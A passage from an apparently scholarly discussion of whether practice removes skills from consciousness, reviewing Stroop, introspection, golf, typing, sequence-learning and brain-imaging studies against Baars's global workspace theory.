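The network also failed to reproduce the results from day 5. At that stage, shapes and colours interfered substantially with each other in people, but only a little in the network. Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that this was a problem for their model, and thought that it would be hard to explain with other theories too.

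### Making the word easier to ignore

If reading needs some attention, drawing attention away from the word should weaken the effect. Daniel Kahneman and Avishai Henik found in 1981 that a conflicting word slowed people by 202 milliseconds when it was in the same place as the colour, but by only 50 when it was in a neighbouring place. In 1983, Kahneman and Daniel Chajczyk had people name the colour of a bar that had a colour word above or below it. Adding a second word unrelated to colour roughly halved the interference. They inferred that the two words compete for attention, which should not happen if people read every word in view automatically. Tracy Brown and colleagues replied in 1995 that the extra item may just make the colour word harder to see, since strings of letters that aren't words can also dilute its effect.

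In Besner and colleagues' first experiment, 64 students pressed a key to identify the colour of a word that was either fully coloured or grey except for one coloured letter. When the whole word was coloured, they responded 103 milliseconds more slowly if the word conflicted with the colour than if it matched. When only one letter was coloured, the difference was 72 milliseconds.

Besner and colleagues suspected that the matching words encouraged people to read, because reading gives the right answer on those trials. An independent experiment by David Lowe and John Mitterer supports this, as interference grew from 35 to 66 milliseconds when the share of matching trials rose from none to three quarters. Besner and colleagues therefore replaced the matching words with nonwords such as "ret" and "grend" in their second experiment. The 64 new students were 34 milliseconds slower for conflicting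 words than for nonwords when all the letters were coloured, but the difference disappeared when only one letter was coloured.

The researchers concluded that people can be prevented from working out a word's meaning, and that they normally read in the Stroop task because they unknowingly fall back on their usual way of treating words. The researchers also pointed out that Cohen and colleagues' network had no obvious way to produce this result.

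The change may be slightly smaller than the second experiment suggests. The nonwords began with the same two letters as the colour words, and other researchers have found interference from only the first letter of a colour's name. If "ret" in blue slows people too, the result shows only that the complete word added nothing to the effect of its first letters. MacLeod instead replied that automatic reading is a highly specific habit, and that looking for one coloured letter changes how people process the word. James Neely and Todd Kahan objected that people who concentrate on one letter may not see the word properly, so their failure to understand it wouldn't show that reading isn't automatic.

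This last objection does not apply so easily to suggestion, which leaves the display unchanged. In 2002, Amir Raz and colleagues hypnotised people and told them that in a later task they would see meaningless symbols, like the characters of an unknown foreign language. After the hypnosis had ended, Stroop interference disappeared in highly suggestible people but not in less suggestible ones. Later experiments also found that suggestion reduces interference, though often without removing it. In follow-up work, Raz and colleagues tested whether people were blurring their vision or looking away from the word, and thought this an unlikely explanation. However, the result concerns a minority of people, and the less suggestible participants presumably wanted to ignore the word too.

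In *Controlled information processing, automaticity, and the burden of proof*, the psychologist Brian Anderson (2017) offers a way to reconcile these findings with the idea that reading is involuntary. Researchers usually call a process involuntary if something irrelevant triggers it, preferably when this harms performance. But a process can pass this test and still depend on a person's goals. For example, people searching for something red involuntarily notice other red things, but not things of other colours. Rewards also matter. In one series of Stroop experiments, words interfered more if they named colours that had earned people money. So a person may be unable to stop reading a word at a given moment, even though their goals and expectations helped determine how strongly it affects them.

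### Understanding the word or preparing to say it

A word could interfere because people understand it, because they get ready to say it, or both. If colouring one letter reduces the interference only by weakening the urge to say the word, people may still be reading it for meaning.

Some of the delay clearly arises when people choose an answer. Gordon Redding and David Gerjets found 177 milliseconds of interference when people spoke their answers and 98 when they pressed keys. Words also interfere more if they are possible answers in the task. Dunbar had people name pictures of five animals. They took 657 milliseconds to name each picture without a conflicting word, 781 with the name of another animal in the set, and 748 with the name of an animal outside the set. MacLeod and MacDonald describe how bilingual people who had to say "red" answered faster when the English word "red" appeared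 in red ink, but more slowly when the French word "rouge" did. The two words mean the same, so the delay must come from their different forms or pronunciations.

Other results suggest that meaning also contributes. When bilinguals name colours in one language and the words are in their other language, the interference is typically about three quarters as large as when both are in the same language. Similar sound alone is unlikely to explain this, although people might translate the words. Words that are only associated with a colour, such as "sky", also slow people down when the ink is a different colour.

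Maria Augustinova and Ludovic Ferrand used such words to test the effect of colouring a single letter. In their experiments, it reduced the interference from colour names but not from associated words. Suggestion had the same effect. They concluded that people still read for meaning and that both methods mainly reduced the competition between answers. This directly challenges Besner's conclusion that people had stopped processing the meaning.

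Conflicts of meaning are hard to separate from conflicts between answers. "Sky" may bring "blue" to mind, and "blue" may then compete as an answer. *The Locus of the Stroop Effect* (Parris, Augustinova and Ferrand, 2019) introduced a collection of studies on such questions. In a longer review in 2022, the same three researchers and two colleagues concluded that existing methods could not cleanly separate the two. They found better evidence for another conflict, between the tasks of reading and naming colours, which can arise with any readable word. Because Augustinova and Ferrand co-wrote the review, it is a good reason not to rely too heavily on their earlier conclusion.

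### Unwanted words that people see clearly

Besner and colleagues summarise the usual theory as saying that skilled readers process the irrelevant word "without consciousness or intent". These are separate claims, and the Stroop effect is evidence only for the lack of intent. The word normally appears in plain view, right where people are looking for the colour, and they take more than half a second to answer. Sometimes they say the word by mistake. In Moors's terms, their reading is unintentional and only partly controlled, but they are usually conscious of its output, though they may not be conscious of all the steps that led to it.

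In 1983, Anthony Marcel showed a colour word very briefly, then masked it with a pattern, and found interference even when people could not report whether a word had appeared. Jim Cheesman and Philip Merikle repeated the experiment with a stricter test of what people could detect. The word had no effect when people's guesses about it were no better than chance, but it still affected how fast they named the colour when they said they couldn't see it yet guessed better than chance.

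When Cheesman and Merikle varied how often the word matched the colour in a further experiment, however, people took advantage of frequent matches only when they were aware of seeing the words. This fits Baars's view that people need consciousness to use information in a new way, although the words they were aware of were also displayed more clearly.

Baars can say that people stay conscious of the unwanted word, as they do of a trained search target, because they cannot predict it. His claim is about the details of how they read the word, and the fact that a practised skill has become hard to stop doesn't support it.

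## Were the steps ever conscious, or only their results?

A skilled reader who sees the word "green" is not conscious of how the letters become a word. Baars would say that practice has taken these details out of consciousness, which assumes that they were once in it. A child learning to read may sound out each letter and then blend the sounds. The child is conscious of the letters and the sounds, but probably not of how a letter brings its sound to mind.

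Some psychologists have thought that people are never conscious of the steps in their thinking, only of the results. The neuropsychologist Karl Lashley argued in the 1950s that no activity of the mind is ever conscious. In his view, people find order in what they see and say but do not experience how that order is made. In 1962, the psychologist George Miller wrote that the result of thinking, not the process, appears in consciousness. His example was a person who gives their mother's maiden name at once but, when asked how they thought of it, can only say that it just came to them.

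If Lashley and Miller were right, the steps were never conscious, so practice could not have removed them from consciousness. That would undermine Baars's comparison of novices with experts, because the novice's steps would be as unconscious as the expert's. The two could differ only in how long the steps took and how many results came to mind along the way.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) noted that Miller and others who took this position had generalised from research on perception and memory and cited no data on judgement or problem solving. Nisbett and Wilson set out to supply the missing evidence.

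### Asking people what influenced them

In one study, 52 passers-by examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then did a word association task. Learning the pair "ocean–moon", for instance, was meant to make them more likely to answer "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the share of expected answers rose from 10% to 20% on average. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave the pairs as a reason for their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mother used it.

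Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people who explain their own behaviour are usually judging which causes sound plausible, much as an onlooker would. In one experiment, women read a job applicant's file, rated her, and said how much each of five details had influenced them. Other women, who had not seen the file, said how such details would influence them. The two groups gave very similar answers. The readers were accurate about what influenced their ratings of the applicant's intelligence, with a correlation of 0.94 between their reports and the details' true effects, but for how much they liked her the correlation was −0.31. Each correlation compared only five averages, however, and critics who reanalysed the data found clear evidence that the women had some access to their own thinking.

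These experiments show fairly convincingly that people often don't know why they did something, but they reveal less about the steps of a skill. A shopper who favours the stockings on the right may not have thought about their position, so there may have been nothing to report. But someone who adds two numbers and says "I carried the one" is reporting a thought rather than guessing at a cause.

Nisbett and Wilson agreed that people can often describe the intermediate results of a series of mental operations, but denied that this amounts to describing the operations themselves. An acquaintance of theirs was sure he knew how he had recalled his mother's maiden name, because he had first thought of his uncle's surname, which was the same. But he could not say how he had recalled his uncle's surname.

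### Reports from short-term memory

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, replied that people can report accurately on what passes through short-term memory, which holds the few things they are attending to at a given moment. People who think aloud draw on it directly, but those who answer a question later have to search long-term memory and may fill the gaps by guessing. Ericsson and Simon thought many of the questions in the earlier studies were bound to fail because they came too late or required information that had never been in anyone's mind, such as why a person had behaved differently from people in another group.

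They had good evidence that people can report the rules they are following. Dulany and O'Connell asked people to sort illustrated cards into two piles and to state their rule each time. On all but 11 of 34,408 trials, people put the card where they had said they would. The sorters may simply have been keeping to what they had just said, but that can't explain the results of a study by Frankel and others, in which people described only afterwards what they had based their responses on. Their descriptions fitted more than 90% of the responses.

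Nisbett and Wilson interpreted a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier differently from Ericsson and Simon. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart for anyone to hold both. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord moving. Within 45 seconds, they had typically tied a weight to a cord and swung it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even after persistent questioning. Nisbett and Wilson added that people who also got a useless hint credited that one instead. Ericsson and Simon pointed out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention the hint. The others said the solution had come in a single step. They may have had no intermediate thoughts to report, though that doesn't explain why people credited the useless hint.

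Ericsson and Simon argued that practice reduces how much passes through short-term memory, and they compared the change to compiling a computer program. An interpreter works through the instructions one at a time whenever the program runs, whereas a compiler translates them all in advance. The compiled program typically runs about ten times faster, but its intermediate values are harder to inspect.

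An experiment by Dean and Martin fits this account. People first learned to pair item A with item B, then B with C, and finally A with C. Most of them reported using at least one of the linking items. Another group, who practised the final pairs for ten extra trials, reported significantly fewer links. This group had probably stopped needing the links, although they also had more time to forget them.

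Ericsson and Simon observed that their list of what people can report was almost the same as their opponents'. Both included sensations, plans and intermediate results. The only disagreement they could find was about awareness of ongoing processes, and even there they did not expect people to report very small steps. They thought short-term memory registers only steps that last at least a second or two. Recognising a face or a word may take less than a tenth of a second and leaves only its result there. Like Anderson's theory of rules, their model applies to consciousness only if people are conscious of roughly what they hold in mind.

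### One sum at three levels of skill

Mental arithmetic shows what the two sides agree on. In Ericsson and Simon's example, an adult adding 3 and 4 has the two numbers, the idea of adding, and the answer in mind, but no intermediate steps. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 also has to keep track of a carried 3 and the partial product 315.

Suppose three people add 48 and 36 in their heads. A child knows the smaller sums but has to count on from 8 to add 6. An adult remembers that 8 and 6 make 14, and then carries. An expert has practised so much that 84 seems to come at once.

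| Event | Kind | Child | Adult | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting from 8 and 6 to 14 | Step | By counting | From memory | May not happen |
| 9, 10, 11, 12, 13 | Intermediate results | In mind | Not produced | Not produced |
| 14 | Intermediate result | In mind | In mind | Not produced or not noticed |
| Splitting 14 into 4 units and a ten to carry | Step | Happens | Happens | May not happen |
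| 4 units and 1 ten | Intermediate results | In mind | In mind | Not produced or not noticed |
| Adding 4, 3 and 1 to get the tens | Step | Happens | Happens | May not happen |
| 8 tens | Intermediate result | In mind | In mind | Not produced or not noticed |
| 84 | Final result | In mind | In mind | In mind |

The child can explain how she reached 14, because 9, 10, 11, 12 and 13 came to mind on the way. If someone asks how she got from 9 to 10, she can only say that 10 comes next. Breaking a step into smaller ones gives her more results to notice, but she never observes the move from one result to the next. Miller seems to be right about beginners as well as experts.

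His claim could easily become true by definition. The child also knows that she is counting and that she has to stop after six numbers. If these thoughts are also classed as results, no report could show that someone was aware of a process. Ericsson and Simon complained that their opponents had never defined the difference between content and process. Moors's definition of a process as a transition helps with the smallest steps, which people do seem unable to observe. But an adult who is aware of 14, the carried ten, the 8 tens and 84, and knows what she is doing with each, has followed the addition in an ordinary sense, even though she cannot say how any one of the numbers came to mind.

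Baars's comparison requires the beginner to be conscious of something that the expert is not. The intermediate results satisfy the beginner's half of this requirement, because the beginner is conscious of them.

The expert's half of the comparison is less certain. If the expert retrieves 84 from memory, she no longer produces 14. If she still adds the units and the tens, but too quickly for the results to reach short-term memory, she produces 14 without noticing it. Baars would have a conscious and an unconscious version of the same event only in the second case. Ericsson and Simon left both possibilities open. They wrote that practised people still carry out the intermediate steps, but also that practice reduces the number of tests they perform.

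An experimenter could look for traces of the missing numbers. If the expert still works with units and tens, she should take slightly longer over sums that involve carrying, and her occasional mistakes should include 74, the answer without the carried ten. She might also recognise the number 14 a little faster just after doing the sum. If she simply remembers 84, there is no particular reason to expect this pattern.

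### What fades in a trained search

Baars similarly distinguished the act from its result. He argued that in a trained search, the act of finding the target should fade from consciousness while the target remains conscious. He presented this as a consequence of his theory and cited no reports from searchers about the act.

The act might consist of comparing items in memory with items in view. In 1966, Saul Sternberg gave people a set of digits to remember and asked whether a new digit belonged to it. The time they took depended on the size of the set but not on the digit's position in it, as if they kept comparing after they had found a match. Baars thought it would be silly to do this consciously. He wrote that the task soon becomes automatic, so that people are "no longer aware of comparing every item in memory" with the new one.

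Saying that practiced searchers are "no longer" aware of searching implies that they once were, and Sternberg's results give no evidence of that. Each comparison takes only a few hundredths of a second. Shiffrin and Schneider classed such comparisons as veiled even in controlled search, so a beginner would not notice them either. If searching consists of these comparisons, it was never conscious, and practice could not have taken it out of consciousness.

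Searchers also do things they can notice, such as the rehearsal that Shiffrin and Schneider's letter searchers largely gave up with practice. But rehearsing a list means having the names of the letters in mind one after another, so practice again removed a series of conscious contents.

The distinction between the act and the target therefore does not save the idea that practice makes conscious operations unconscious. Baars can give up that idea and keep most of his theory, in which the workspace holds contents and unconscious processors perform the operations, for beginners as well as experts. He himself remarked that in mental addition people may be aware of two numbers and then perform the process of adding them. The objection does not affect Pani's experiment, because a mental image is a content, and people reported being less conscious of it as they practised.

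A beginner at the piano may think "fourth finger next" just before a high note. This thought is an intermediate result, and with practice she may play the note without it. But even as a beginner, she was not conscious of how the thought came to her or how it moved her finger.

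## What skilled performers can and cannot report

A golfer who says "I kept my head still" may be describing what she felt during the putt, remembering it a minute later, or repeating what her coach taught her. Practice may affect these three kinds of report differently. Over the years, she may remember less of each putt even as she learns more about putting. Most of the studies of golfers and typists that psychologists often cite measured memory or general knowledge, although they are used as evidence about what experts experience.

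A person's general knowledge can even be wrong about their own actions. In *Do we reflect while performing skillful actions?*, Bermúdez describes how coaches teach cricket batters always to watch the ball, and the batters seem to believe that they do. Eye-tracking shows that a batter's eyes leave the ball early and jump to where it should bounce, and that experts' eyes jump sooner, so the batters are reporting a rule they learned rather than something they noticed.

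### Golfers' memory for a single putt

In 2001, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr compared what golfers know about putting with what they remember of one putt. *An Analysis of Expertise-Induced Amnesia* (Barr, 2024) describes their first experiment, in which members of a university golf team and students who had never played golf made 70 putts from the same spot, 1.5 metres from the target. Twice during the session they wrote down the steps in a successful putt, and at the end they described the putt they had just made. The experts wrote more than the novices about putting in general but less about their own last putt. Beilock and Carr called this expertise-induced amnesia and explained that a practised stroke runs without step-by-step attention, so the golfer stores little about it.

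In the second experiment, people putted from nine different spots, sometimes using a "funny putter" with an S-shaped, oddly weighted shaft. Experienced golfers again described their putts more briefly than novices did when using a normal putter, but not when using the funny putter. Evidently they remembered less only when the club suited their routine. But the funny putter may also have felt strange enough to mention, like the stiff steering wheel in Baars's example.

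In a later experiment, experienced golfers listened to words while putting. Afterwards they recognised more of the words than novices did but remembered less about specific putts. This fits the second view well, since people remember what they attend to. It also fits Baars's view, that they were not conscious of the stroke, and the fourth view, that they felt it but then forgot it.

Simon Høffding and Barbara Montero objected that the experiments grouped people by skill, not by how automatic their putting was, so they could not show that automatic actions are the ones people forget. In *Expertise, mind wandering, and amnesia* (2018), Høffding concluded that the notion explains very little about expertise.

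Chess provides a counterexample, since Bobby Fischer could recall more than 1,000 moves from his 22 games after a 1970 tournament of five-minute games. Barr nevertheless found expertise-induced amnesia in a study of 30 chess players. The two findings need not conflict, because Fischer recalled moves, while Barr counted how many of four phases of thinking players mentioned when describing how they chose a move. A strong player may remember the move and forget the thinking, or the move may have come to mind at once, leaving little thinking to remember. The third view predicts the latter.

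### Thinking aloud on the green

In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson objected to the question Beilock and Carr had asked. The golfers had to imagine that a friend had just walked in and describe the putt so that the friend could make the same one. This invites instructions. One expert's answer listed steps from looking at the putt and placing the putter to swinging and looking up, most of which a bystander could have described.

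Arsal and her co-authors instead had 52 student golfers think aloud while they putted over about one or two metres. The more skilled golfers said more, especially about the distance of the putt and how to play it:

| Thoughts per putt | Less skilled | More skilled |
|---|---|---|
| All relevant thoughts | 4.08 | 5.97 |
| Short putts | 3.93 | 5.58 |
| Long putts | 4.24 | 6.37 |
| Thoughts about strategy | 0.67 | 1.47 |

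Thinking aloud made people slower but did not significantly change how many putts they holed. The experimenters knew which golfers were skilled and may have unintentionally encouraged them, but the study captures experience at the time much more closely than a written description does. It is good evidence against the idea that an expert's mind is empty.

This is weaker evidence against Baars, who expects experts to be conscious of goals and of whatever is uncertain. The crucial thoughts are about the movement itself, and the two groups did not differ significantly in how much they mentioned it. If practice had removed the stroke from consciousness, the skilled golfers should have mentioned it less. But neither group mentioned it much, and a golfer can feel the club in her hands without having a thought about it that she could say aloud. *Expertise in green reading* compared 12 professionals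 with 12 amateurs and found that the amateurs did talk more about technique once they were on the green, while the professionals talked more about planning.

One result from Arsal's team supports Baars. When skilled golfers repeated a putt from the same spot, the average number of thoughts they reported fell from 6.31 to 5.64, although the number for less skilled golfers did not change significantly. John Toner and Aidan Moran had asked expert golfers for their thoughts only after 15 identical putts, and recorded about two thoughts per putt. Repetition may have made the putt too predictable to think about, but Toner and Moran also did not train their golfers to think aloud, which may have lowered the count too.

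Delay greatly affects what people report. Whitehead compared what golfers said while playing with what they said in interviews afterwards, and found that the factors they named as influencing their decisions overlapped by only 38 to 41%. If golfers' later reports leave out so much of what they had already put into words, they could easily leave out the feel of a stroke too. But asking sooner and more often can harm performance. Flegal and Anderson, in *Overthinking skilled motor performance*, found that describing their putting in detail made the more skilled golfers worse when they repeated the task.

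### What typists know about the keyboard

Typing is useful for this question because a computer records every movement. *What skilled typists don't know about the QWERTY keyboard* (Snyder, Ashitaka and colleagues, 2013) tested general knowledge of the skill by giving 100 people a blank keyboard on paper and 80 seconds to write in the letters. They typed 72 words a minute on average, with 94% accuracy, but placed only about 15 of the 26 letters correctly. When the experimenters asked about one key at a time, accuracy rose to 79%, so some of the errors on the blank keyboard came from the test format.

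According to Vanderbilt University's *Study gives new meaning to ‘let your fingers do the walking’* (2013), the researchers also had 24 skilled typists learn the Dvorak keyboard, which arranges the letters differently. Once the typists were reasonably proficient, they could place about 17 letters. If learners memorised the keys and then forgot them through disuse, recent learners should have done much better. Gordon Logan, who supervised the study, concluded that typists cannot know the layout because "we don't consciously learn how to do it in the first place".

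That is a problem for the usual story, in which the details start out conscious and fade. But the test does not fully support Logan's conclusion. The learners took it after they had become fairly good, so it could not show what they knew in the first hour. Someone hunting for the letter P sees it when she finds it, whether or not she ever memorises where it is. Asking a skilled typist to label a blank keyboard also does not show what she feels as she types. She might feel her little finger stretch for the P every time and still put the letter in the wrong place on paper.

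### Two loops and two ways of noticing a mistake

Logan and Matthew Crump explain typing with two nested control loops. In the outer loop, the typist chooses the next word and checks that it appears on the screen. In the inner loop, that word sets off a series of letters, each letter sets off a keystroke, and the typist checks the keystrokes by the feel of the fingers on the keys. The outer loop works with whole words, so a typist doesn't need to know which finger types which letter. Asking typists to attend to their hands disrupts their typing, which is expected if they normally leave the keystrokes to the inner loop.

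In 2010, Logan and Crump separated the two checks by altering what typists saw. Their program sometimes corrected a mistake before it reached the screen, and sometimes inserted a mistake into a correctly typed word.

| What the typist typed | What the screen showed | Did typing slow down? | What typists tended to report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct word | Correct word | No | Correct |
| Error | Error | Yes | Own error |
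| Error | Correct word | Yes | Correct |
| Correct word | Error | No | Own error |

Typists slowed down after real mistakes, whatever the screen showed, but their reports mostly matched what it showed. National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing* reports that about 20% of them noticed nothing unusual, even when the researchers asked directly whether the computer might have corrected some words.

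The slowing, which does not depend on what the typist reports, shows that her nervous system registered the wrong key even when she was ready to take credit for a correct word. This favours Baars's idea that practised details are handled outside consciousness. The keystroke did not determine her report, but she may still have felt the slip for an instant, then seen the correct word and trusted her eyes.

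Logan's account assumes that typists have to deliberate consciously to repair a mistake. Pinet and Nozari (2022), in *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, tested this with nearly 15,000 errors. People heard a word of seven or eight letters, had 1.8 seconds to type it, and then said whether they had made an error, counting any that they had corrected. In the first study, they denied making an error on 173 (19%) of the 900 trials in which they had used backspace. In the second study, which had clearer questions, the share was 10%. Whenever people denied an error after using backspace, they were then asked whether they had tried to correct one, and they still said no in 61% of these cases.

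Pinet and Nozari then tested whether typists failed to report corrections because they had forgotten them. People usually remember the beginning and end of a list best, so forgotten corrections should be most common in the middle of a word. Unreported corrections were, if anything, most common at the two ends. Pinet and Nozari took this to rule out forgetting. It does count against one kind of forgetting, but memory for pressing backspace may not work like memory for a list of letters. Unreported corrections would also not cluster in the middle if the experience of making them vanished before the typist could store it.

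The reports were also unreliable in the other direction, since on 825 trials people said they had tried to correct an error when they had not pressed backspace. Still, they reported 80 to 90% of the errors they did try to correct. Most cases therefore fit Baars's claim that a surprise brings a practised action back into consciousness.

### Questions at unpredictable moments

Researchers can use thought probes, interrupting people to ask what is on their minds, which leaves less time to forget. In 2017, Carryl Baldwin and colleagues had people drive the same monotonous simulated motorway on five days. At occasional tones, the drivers reported whether their minds were on the driving or elsewhere. They often reported mind-wandering, but no more often on later days than earlier ones. The drivers already knew how to drive, so five more days of practice may have been too little to matter.

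When Malia Mason and colleagues compared new and familiar versions of memory tasks in 2007, people's minds wandered more during the sequences they had practised for several days. This directly supports the second view, that practice frees attention for other things.

It is weaker evidence about consciousness of the practised task because, as in the Edinburgh driving game, a driver who answers "elsewhere" may still have been dimly aware of the road. To separate the views, researchers would have to ask her about a particular detail, such as whether her foot was on the accelerator, and check her answer against a record of the pedals.

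### Awareness that grows with training

In some tasks, awareness increases with practice. Mary Jo Nissen and Peter Bullemer introduced the best-known such task in 1987. A light appears in one of four positions, and the person presses the key below it. The lights follow a repeating sequence, but participants aren't told this. They get faster with practice and slow down again if the order becomes random, so they have learned something about the sequence. Only some of them can describe it afterwards.

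Researchers still dispute whether people learn a sequence of key presses unconsciously. In 2001, Arnaud Destrebecqz and Axel Cleeremans trained people to press keys in response to lights that followed a sequence, then asked them to produce key presses that avoided it. Those who had trained with no pause between each response and the next light kept producing parts of the sequence, as if they did not know what to avoid. Those who had trained with a quarter-second pause could avoid it. Leonora Wilkinson and David Shanks ran similar experiments in 2004 and found that people could control their use of the sequence, which suggests that they knew it consciously.

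These tests are given after training, but Hilde Haider and colleagues looked for the onset of awareness during it. They looked for a sudden drop in response times, which is common among people who can later describe the sequence. Haider and Peter Frensch think people become aware of the sequence when their own behaviour surprises them, for instance when they notice that they are pressing a key too early, and that they then look for a reason and find the pattern.

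Here the order is the reverse of Baars's: the skill improves first and awareness may follow. Cleeremans fits both orders into one proposal, in which practice gradually makes a representation stronger, more stable and more distinct. Early on, the representation is too weak to become conscious, though it can already speed up a response. With more training, it becomes strong enough to influence behaviour considerably but is still unreliable, so this is when people most need to be aware of it in order to control it. Later still, it is so strong and well adapted that it can operate without control, and people have less need to be aware of it.

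In Cleeremans's account, people can be conscious of well-practised knowledge but no longer have to be, which is closer to the second view than to Baars's. The sequence experiments support the rise but provide much less evidence about the fall, because most last only one or a few sessions. Testing the fall would require training people on one sequence for weeks and asking them the same questions about awareness throughout.

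### Brief experience or none

If an experimenter stops the pianist and asks which finger played the high note, and she says she doesn't know, there are at least four possible explanations. She may have felt nothing, or felt the key too briefly to remember it, as Baars's idea of momentary access allows. She may also remember the feeling but be unable to tell that it belonged to her fourth finger, or have a faint impression that she thinks is too uncertain to mention. Speelman and Shadbolt faced a similar difficulty with their dot counters, who may have attended to their answers and not to their method, and so no longer had the information to report.

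Better questions can help narrow down why a pianist fails to report which finger she used. If she only lacks the word, she could lift the finger instead of naming it. Asking her immediately leaves less time to forget, and a graded scale lets her report faint impressions. Thomas Ramsøy and Morten Overgaard's Perceptual Awareness Scale has four levels: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear one. If practice only shortens a broadcast, her ratings might first drift down to something like "brief glimpse", but many of these answers would become "no" if she were asked a yes-or-no question.

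A wrong response normally produces a negative brain wave within about a tenth of a second. Pinet and Nozari cite evidence that the wave also follows errors people do not report, which suggests that the brain detects some mistakes unconsciously. *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?* draws on a study in which Shani Shalgi and Leon Deouell had people bet on whether they had been right. When people made an error but bet confidently that they had not, the wave did not appear. People had probably half suspected some of the errors that earlier work counted as unnoticed.

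Graded reports of this kind are still rare in research on skills. *Are fluent letter dyads really fluent?* (2025) examined how easy typists feel it is to type particular pairs of letters and how fast they actually type them, and found no earlier research on the connection.

Researchers can also do without reports for part of an experiment. When each eye sees a different moving pattern, people usually see one pattern at a time, and small reflexive eye movements follow the one they see. Experimenters can first check these movements against what people say, then stop asking. A similar signal for touch could show whether the pianist still feels each key when nobody has told her to notice it. But the signal might track only whether the key was registered, as the typists' slowing did, and ruling that out would be difficult. Dennett's objection to brain activity identified with the help of reports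 would also apply to this signal.

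## What falling brain activity during practice shows

Brain scans are another way to track a skill without relying on what people say about it. If practice removes a skill from the global workspace, the brain areas that form the workspace should be less active when people perform the skill. Many researchers have found roughly this pattern in the frontal and parietal lobes. But activity can also fall for reasons unrelated to consciousness.

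### A workspace made of neurons

Baars defined the workspace by what it does. Dehaene, Kerszberg and Changeux (1998) suggested in *A neuronal model of a global workspace in effortful cognitive tasks* that it might consist of neurons with long fibres connecting distant brain areas. They expected these neurons to be especially common in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, and in the lower parietal cortex, further back. In their model, only one pattern of activity can occupy this network at a time. That pattern amplifies the specialised processors a task requires and suppresses those that interfere. In lecture slides from February, Dehaene (2026) still credits Baars with the idea of the workspace.

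To make the proposal precise, Dehaene and colleagues simulated the Stroop task. Their network, like Cohen's, has stronger connections from words to answers than from colours to answers. But Cohen and colleagues set the direction of attention themselves, whereas this network has to learn by trial and error to favour the colour.

The network can name a colour with no word present, or read a word in conflicting ink, without any workspace activity. When the task changes to naming the ink of a conflicting word, it goes on reading the words and makes a series of errors. The errors make the workspace more active, and for about 30 trials the workspace runs through varying patterns until it settles on one that amplifies the colour and suppresses the word. At first, any lapse in this pattern causes an error. With more practice the network needs it less and less, because each response also changes the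 direct connections:

change in strength = ε × R × S(sending) × (2 × S(receiving) − 1)

Here ε is a small learning rate, R is +1 after a correct answer and −1 after an error, and each S is the activity of a unit, from 0 to 1. Suppose the word "green" appears in red ink and the network correctly answers "red". The units for red ink and the answer "red" both have activities close to 1, so the connection between them grows by about ε. The suppressed unit for the word "green" might still have an activity of 0.2, while the unit for the answer "green" is close to 0, so the connection between those two shrinks by about 0.2ε. After enough correct answers, the ink colour determines the answer without help from the workspace.

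A signal called vigilance controls how excitable the workspace is. It falls by a tenth of its value after each correct answer and rises halfway to its maximum of 1 after each error. If vigilance is at 0.2, for example, one error raises it to 0.6, and ten correct answers in a row bring it back to about 0.2.

Dehaene and colleagues predicted that brain areas rich in workspace neurons would show little activity during routine tasks, become active suddenly when a new task begins, become less active with practice, and become active again after an error. They also predicted that these areas would be active whenever a person has to delay a response, even in an easy task.

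The fall in activity is partly built into the model, because vigilance is set to drop after every success. The more interesting result is that the network can still do the task afterwards. Dehaene and colleagues limited their claims to mental effort and did not offer the simulation as a full account of a conscious workspace. They were right to be careful, because workspace activity in this model follows effort more closely than consciousness. The simulated network names a patch of red with no workspace activity, but a person who does this is normally conscious of the red.

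### Thinking of a verb for a noun

Some of the best-known evidence is older than the model. In *Practice-related changes in human brain functional anatomy during nonmotor learning*, Raichle, Fiez and colleagues (1994) asked people to say a suitable verb for each noun they were shown. For comparison, people also repeated the nouns. The researchers used positron emission tomography (PET), which measures blood flow as an indirect sign of neural activity. At first, thinking of verbs produced more activity than repeating nouns in the anterior cingulate cortex (on the inner surface of the frontal lobes), the left prefrontal cortex, the left posterior temporal cortex and the right side of the cerebellum. After less than 15 minutes of practice with the same list, activity in all these areas had fallen so far that the researchers could no longer distinguish the circuits used for the two tasks. A new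 list of nouns reversed the changes.

The simulation produces this pattern, but Dehaene and colleagues already knew the result and cited it in support of their model, so the match was not an independent test. The new list does rule out some simple explanations, because activity should have stayed low if people had just become tired or used to the scanner.

Kelly and Garavan pointed out another explanation in *Human Functional Neuroimaging of Brain Changes Associated with Practice* (2005). By the end of practice, people were giving a stock answer to about 90% of the nouns. They had stopped searching for a verb and were remembering the one they had said before, much as Logan's participants stopped counting through the alphabet. The scans therefore compared searching with remembering, rather than a conscious search with an unconscious one.

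*Time Course of Activating Brain Areas in Generating Verbal Associations* describes a related experiment in which thinking of a use for a word activated frontal attention areas after 170 milliseconds, a left frontal area after 250 and a left temporoparietal area involved in language after 650. Brief practice reduced all three responses. They returned when people had to give a new use for a word they had already practised. The word was familiar by then, so the need to find a new answer brought the responses back.

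### The same areas in many tasks

Brain activity also falls with practice on tasks that don't involve words. In 2005, Jason Chein and Walter Schneider combined the results of earlier imaging studies and added an experiment of their own. They concluded that the same network of control areas supports the learning of very different tasks and becomes less active with practice.

In *Task learning is subserved by a domain-general brain network* (2024), Yeon, Larson and colleagues tested this idea by having 45 people learn six new tasks in about an hour. The tasks included judging the tilt of a striped pattern, rating their confidence in that judgement, and typing short strings of digits. Each task had three versions, and people did two blocks of 30 trials on each. In all six tasks, frontal and parietal areas on both sides of the brain were more active in the first block than in the second. The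 difference was largest for the first version of a task, when people had the most to learn.

However, communication between these areas did not seem to decline. The average correlation between their activity rose slightly, from 0.58 in the first block to 0.62 in the second. If a broadcast consists of distant areas working together, the correlation should fall when the broadcast disappears. But the correlations track slow fluctuations over many seconds, so they cannot show whether any particular content was broadcast. Also, 60 trials are far too few to make most tasks automatic.

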